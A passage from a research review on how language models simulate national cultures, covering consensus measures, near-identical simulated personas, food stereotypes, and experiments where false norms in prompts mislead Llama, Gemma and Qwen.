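| Happiness and well-being | 44%, 36% | −3, −31 points |

On corruption and religion, the models' answers mostly showed the same consensus as people's, but a stronger one. On science and economics, the models' answers also agreed more than people's did, but usually on a different position. On happiness, especially in the less diverse countries, the models' answers lacked the consensus found among people. Overall, the models' answers were more uniform than people's on 10 of the 12 topics in the more diverse countries and on 8 in the less diverse ones.

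These figures may overstate how far models erase disagreement. Careless answers make people look less united than they are, whereas the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time. The consensus was measured across ten models, several of them old, so it doesn't show how varied a population any one model would simulate. The questions also concern values and beliefs rather than norms.

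When a language model simulates people from one country, passing the usual test for a shared culture may be a warning sign that the simulated people hardly differ. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had two Qwen models answer 310 moral dilemmas as four different people from each of 20 countries. The answers passed the test in every country, with a first eigenvalue more than three times the second and typically over 20 times as large. But pairs of these simulated people agreed on about 95% of the dilemmas, and all four agreed on about 90%.

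Consensus theory can also show which countries a model treats as similar. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account of a conference paper, describes a test of eight models on 170 countries. All eight treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine had little in common with its neighbours'. The researchers conclude that the models learned national food as a set of stereotyped labels. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the study's 80 human participants also placed national dishes, like currencies, among the things most specific to a country. Asking for a national dish invites a different answer for every country, even where people eat similar food.

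### Following a false norm

Chatbots often get norms from users or retrieved documents as well as from their training. In CultureLens, models often abandoned a documented national norm when the prompt stated the opposite. Further tests by Arif and colleagues show that the correct information was usually still available inside the model.

Researchers selected cases that Llama and Gemma had answered correctly when given only the country. When they added a false norm, Llama answered 25.5% of these cases correctly and Gemma 17.6%. These figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7% when the researchers blocked the rest of each model's processing from using the false sentence.

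The apparent source of the false norm made a large difference.

| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama: correct advice | Gemma: correct advice | Qwen: correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| As a plain statement | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Naming the country made Llama and Gemma about 10 points less likely to resist the false norm and hardly affected Qwen. The models usually presented the false norm as the named country's custom. Of the answers that departed from the documented norm, more than 80% followed the false one without reservation.

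This is a practical problem for developers who use norm records for retrieval. A chatbot that retrieves NormAd's answer about the empty plate, labelled as coming from a cultural guide, would probably tell a visitor that finishing the food is unacceptable in Egypt. Arif and colleagues tested reversed norms, not overstated ones, but a model whose answers follow a reversed norm would probably also follow an exaggerated one. The three models they tested were fairly small, and larger ones may be less susceptible.

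### The effect of training on country-level statements

None of these studies isolates the effect of training a model on country-level statements. Most test finished models whose training text included guidebooks, novels, surveys and arguments on social media. If such a model treats all Saudis alike, the cause may be country-level statements, a shortage of text by Saudis, or the wording of the prompt.

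Arif and colleagues came closest to an experiment when they further trained the three models on 5,984 situations from 67 countries, with prompts that named only the country and answers based on the Cultural Atlas. The share of advice that matched the documented norms rose by 11.8 percentage points for Llama, 10.0 for Gemma and 4.5 for Qwen. But after the training, false norms in the prompt misled the models more often. The share of correct advice in those cases fell from 17.3% to 5.7% for Llama, from 16.8% to 4.0% for Gemma, and from 40.8% to 15.3% for Qwen.

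Advice also improved for eight countries that the researchers had left out of the training, by 6.8, 8.0 and 3.6 points. More than half of each model's gain therefore carried over to these countries. The models may have learned a general style of cautious, polite advice as well as facts about particular countries. If so, the training could make them treat foreigners as if they were all much the same, which would be a new form of compression. Arif and colleagues did not test for this.

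They also didn't train models on the same norms in another format, so the results can't show whether the country-level wording caused any of these changes. A fair comparison would present the results of one survey as plain national statements, as percentages, and as norms tied to situations or subgroups. Researchers would train a separate copy of the same model on each version, with equal amounts of text, and another copy on unrelated material. They would then measure all three errors separately on norms left out of the training. Even this would show only what the wording adds to a model already trained on many sentences about what Germans, Egyptians and Japanese people do.
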